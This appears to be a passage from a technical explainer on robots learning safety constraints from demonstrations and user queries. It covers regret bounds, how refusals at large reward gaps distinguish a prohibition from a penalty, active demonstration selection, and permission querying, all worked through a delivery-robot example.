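Two theorems by Lindner and colleagues partly answer this objection. They define regret as the difference in reward between the best policy that obeys the true constraints and the best policy in CoCoRL's safe set. Theorem 3 assumes that rewards are weighted sums of the features, that each demonstration is optimal for its own reward, and that the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. The chance of any regret is then at most $\delta$ once the number of demonstrations $k$ satisfies

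$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)} ,$$

where $N$ is an upper bound on the number of corners of the true safe set. Since some corner is always optimal for such rewards, the learner can have regret only if nobody has yet demonstrated a best corner for the new task. With ten corners and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula requires about 1,060 demonstrations. If all ten corners were equally likely to be the best one, 29 would be enough, but the formula also has to cover cases where some corners are rarely the best.

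Theorem 4 does not require perfect demonstrators, only ones who choose better policies more often. Regret still goes to zero in the limit, but the bound on the number of demonstrations is far too large to be useful. It is about $10^{18}$ with ten corners, four features, $\beta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. The figure of 200 from the driving simulation is a better guide to how many the method needs in practice.

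The theorems are consistent with what Kim and colleagues say about replaying. Replaying is enough if the demonstrations cover the kinds of tasks ahead. The learner in Theorem 3 succeeds because someone has already demonstrated the best policy for almost any task it will get. The delivery robot has watched only one job, so it can only repeat the detour, however much more reward the target task gives for entering the zone.

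In the driving simulation, CoCoRL did more than replay demonstrations: it learned from left and right turns and then drove straight on. It could do this because direction was not among the four features, so the safe set limited how often the car could speed or get too close to others, but not where it could go. If "drove straight on" had been a feature, its total would have been zero in every demonstration, and the safe set would have excluded it. How far a cautious learner can generalise therefore depends on which features the designer thinks a rule might restrict.

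Kim and colleagues also rely on this kind of assumption, since they choose in advance a class of constraints that contains the true one.

### The largest gap the demonstrator refused

More demonstrations reduce the cost of caution only if they show something new. For the marked zone, this means demonstrations of jobs on which the short route pays much more than the detour. For a penalty $w$ and a reward gap of $g$ instead of 3, the maximum-entropy probability of a detour becomes

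$$P(\text{detour}\mid w) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(g-w)}} .$$

Under a prohibition the probability is 1, whatever the gap. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives:

| Reward gap | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

A single refusal at a gap of 20 multiplies the odds of a prohibition relative to a penalty of 10 by about 22,000, and it raises the robot's probability of a prohibition from 61% to 99.998%. At a gap of 3, doubling the same odds took about 760 refusals.

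But that figure is misleading because the learner considered no penalty above 10. If a penalty of 40 had been as probable as the prohibition before the refusal, it would be as probable afterwards. Demonstrations therefore support a prohibition only up to the largest reward gap $G$ at which the demonstrator still refused. If the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser, a refusal at $G$ means $w$ is at least $G$. The boundary is less sharp with a noisy demonstrator, because one refusal only halves the odds of a penalty equal to the gap. Seven refusals reduce those odds to less than 1% of their original value.

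This rule also gives a limit on what caution can cost. If the target task's gap $g'$ is no larger than $G$, the robot should take the detour under a prohibition and under every penalty that is still possible. Caution then costs nothing, and the learner doesn't need to know which reading is correct. (A learner that stores a penalty must still make it at least $G$.) If $g'$ is larger than $G$, unnecessary caution costs

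$$g'-w \;\le\; g'-G .$$

After the ten detours, $G$ is 3, so the robot could lose at most about 15 per trip in the target task. If the demonstrator also refused at a gap of 12, that maximum would fall to about 6.

If the demonstrator instead crosses the zone at a gap of 20, there is no absolute rule against entering, and the penalty is probably no more than about 20, unless the crossing was a mistake or fell under an exception. On a job with a gap of 18, the robot still can't be sure the demonstrator would want it to enter, but entering wouldn't break a rule.

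The demonstrator must have really faced the gap. An employee who doesn't know about the short route, or who earns the same either way, hasn't refused anything by taking the detour. One person's refusals are also weak evidence of how strongly someone else dislikes the zone. If a route can incur the penalty several times, the relevant number is the reward gained per unit of penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method uses refusals in a similar way. It learns how the robot moves, generates behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treats this behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids. The differences in reward are probably small because the behaviour stays close to the demonstrations. Recording them would show a planner how much reward the expert gave up to obey each constraint.

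### How many tasks it takes to identify a constraint

Demonstrations of many tasks can show both where a constraint lies and how much reward people will give up to obey it. Lemma 3.2 by Kim and colleagues gives conditions under which such demonstrations determine a cost function up to scale. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, it requires $|S|\times|A|$ distinct expert policies. If each expert uses up the whole cost budget, their occupancy measures lie on the flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. Enough different occupancy measures determine that boundary, just as three points that aren't in a line determine a plane.

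For the seven-by-seven grids of Yue and colleagues, with eight moves from each cell, this would mean 392 experts. Each expert must be optimal for a different reward and able to earn more by violating the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions "quite strong" because meeting them requires demonstrations of a large and diverse set of tasks.

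The lemma also requires each expert's occupancy measure to lie in the interior of the set of possible ones, which means that the expert sometimes takes every available action. An expert who obeys a hard constraint never takes the forbidden actions, so the lemma wouldn't apply to the marked zone even if the robot had watched demonstrations of every possible job.

Kim and colleagues argue that a learner doesn't need to identify the whole constraint, only how it applies in places the learner might reach by pursuing its rewards. Their weaker guarantee holds on average over tasks from the same distribution, and the number of tasks it requires grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints.

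Their maze experiment shows how much a variety of tasks can help. A constraint learned from a single task included walls that didn't exist and would have kept the robot from completing more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them also failed. A single constraint trained on the demonstrations from all ten tasks roughly matched the real walls. Shah and colleagues' method made the same kind of error when it marked harmless cells as forbidden, and demonstrations that pass through more of the environment help to correct such errors.

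### Choosing the next demonstration

A designer can also choose which demonstrations to collect. Lindner and colleagues suggest starting by dividing policies into those known to be safe, those known to be unsafe and those still uncertain. Suppose one demonstrator spends no time in a shared corridor and another spends 4 minutes there. If rewards are weighted sums of the features and both demonstrators are optimal, the second must gain from time in the corridor and would have stayed for 5 minutes if the constraints had allowed it. So 5 minutes is known to be unsafe. The marked zone remains uncertain because every demonstrator spent the same amount of time there, namely none.

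*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) automates the choice for constraints on a robot's position. Its method represents its belief about the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and repeats four steps:

- It draws several possible constraints from this distribution.
- On the boundary of each one, it finds the point where the belief is most uncertain.
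- It picks a start and a goal such that the best path between them should press against the boundary near that point.
- It asks for a demonstration between them and updates the belief.

In simulations with a wheeled robot and three differently shaped obstacles, the method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for a baseline that used random sampling. For a simulated quadcopter, the method classified 99.2% correctly and the baseline 94.2%. The improvement was greatest near the edges of obstacles, where a false constraint can block a useful route.

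The method assumes that the demonstrator's objective is known and that the constraint is hard, so it locates the boundary without testing whether the demonstrator would cross it for a larger reward. It also looks for starts and goals close to the boundary, where the detour is likely to be short. To distinguish a prohibition from a penalty, a designer should instead choose a start and goal for which the detour is very long.

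If none of the delivery robot's future jobs will have a gap above 18, one demonstration at a gap of 23 would be enough for most purposes. If the demonstrator refused to cross, the odds of any penalty up to 18, relative to a prohibition, would fall by a factor of about 150 or more, and the robot could take the detour and almost certainly lose nothing by it. If the demonstrator crossed, the robot could stop treating the zone as off limits.

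### Asking the demonstrator

Asking whether there is a rule may be easier. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study a robot that changes only what its user has explicitly permitted it to change. The robot already has one safe policy, like the delivery robot's detour, and asks questions to find a better one. It chooses its questions to limit how much reward it might still be missing in the worst case.

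*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, describes a robot that starts without a safe way to do its job. For example, every route might involve dirtying a carpet, moving a box or opening a door, and the robot doesn't know which of these the user would mind. It asks the user, and treats each as forbidden until it gets an answer. Standing still would satisfy these restrictions but accomplish nothing, so the researchers also require the robot to reach its goal. If it learns that no permitted route exists, it stops and tells the user.

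The order of the questions affects how many are needed. In one of the researchers' examples, two routes require permission A, which the user has a 50% chance of granting. One route also requires permission B and the other permission C, each with a 60% chance. A simple strategy starts with B or C, because the user is more likely to grant them, and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about A first reduces the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. Finding the best order takes too much computation in large problems, but their algorithm found nearly optimal questions with much less.

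The wording of the question matters too, because someone who merely dislikes having robots in the zone might also answer no to "May I go in?" A designer could instead ask, "Should I go in if it saves an hour?" A no to that question would be like a refusal at a large gap, although people may not do what they say they would.

For the delivery robot, a reliable answer about the rule remains useful as long as the rule and the job stay the same. An answer worth about 3.5 units per trip is worth about 350 units over a hundred trips, so the robot should ask even if this delays the first delivery considerably. But asking can cause much longer delays when many robots need answers at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. One piece of shared information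 can replace many separate questions if all the robots are unsure about the same thing.
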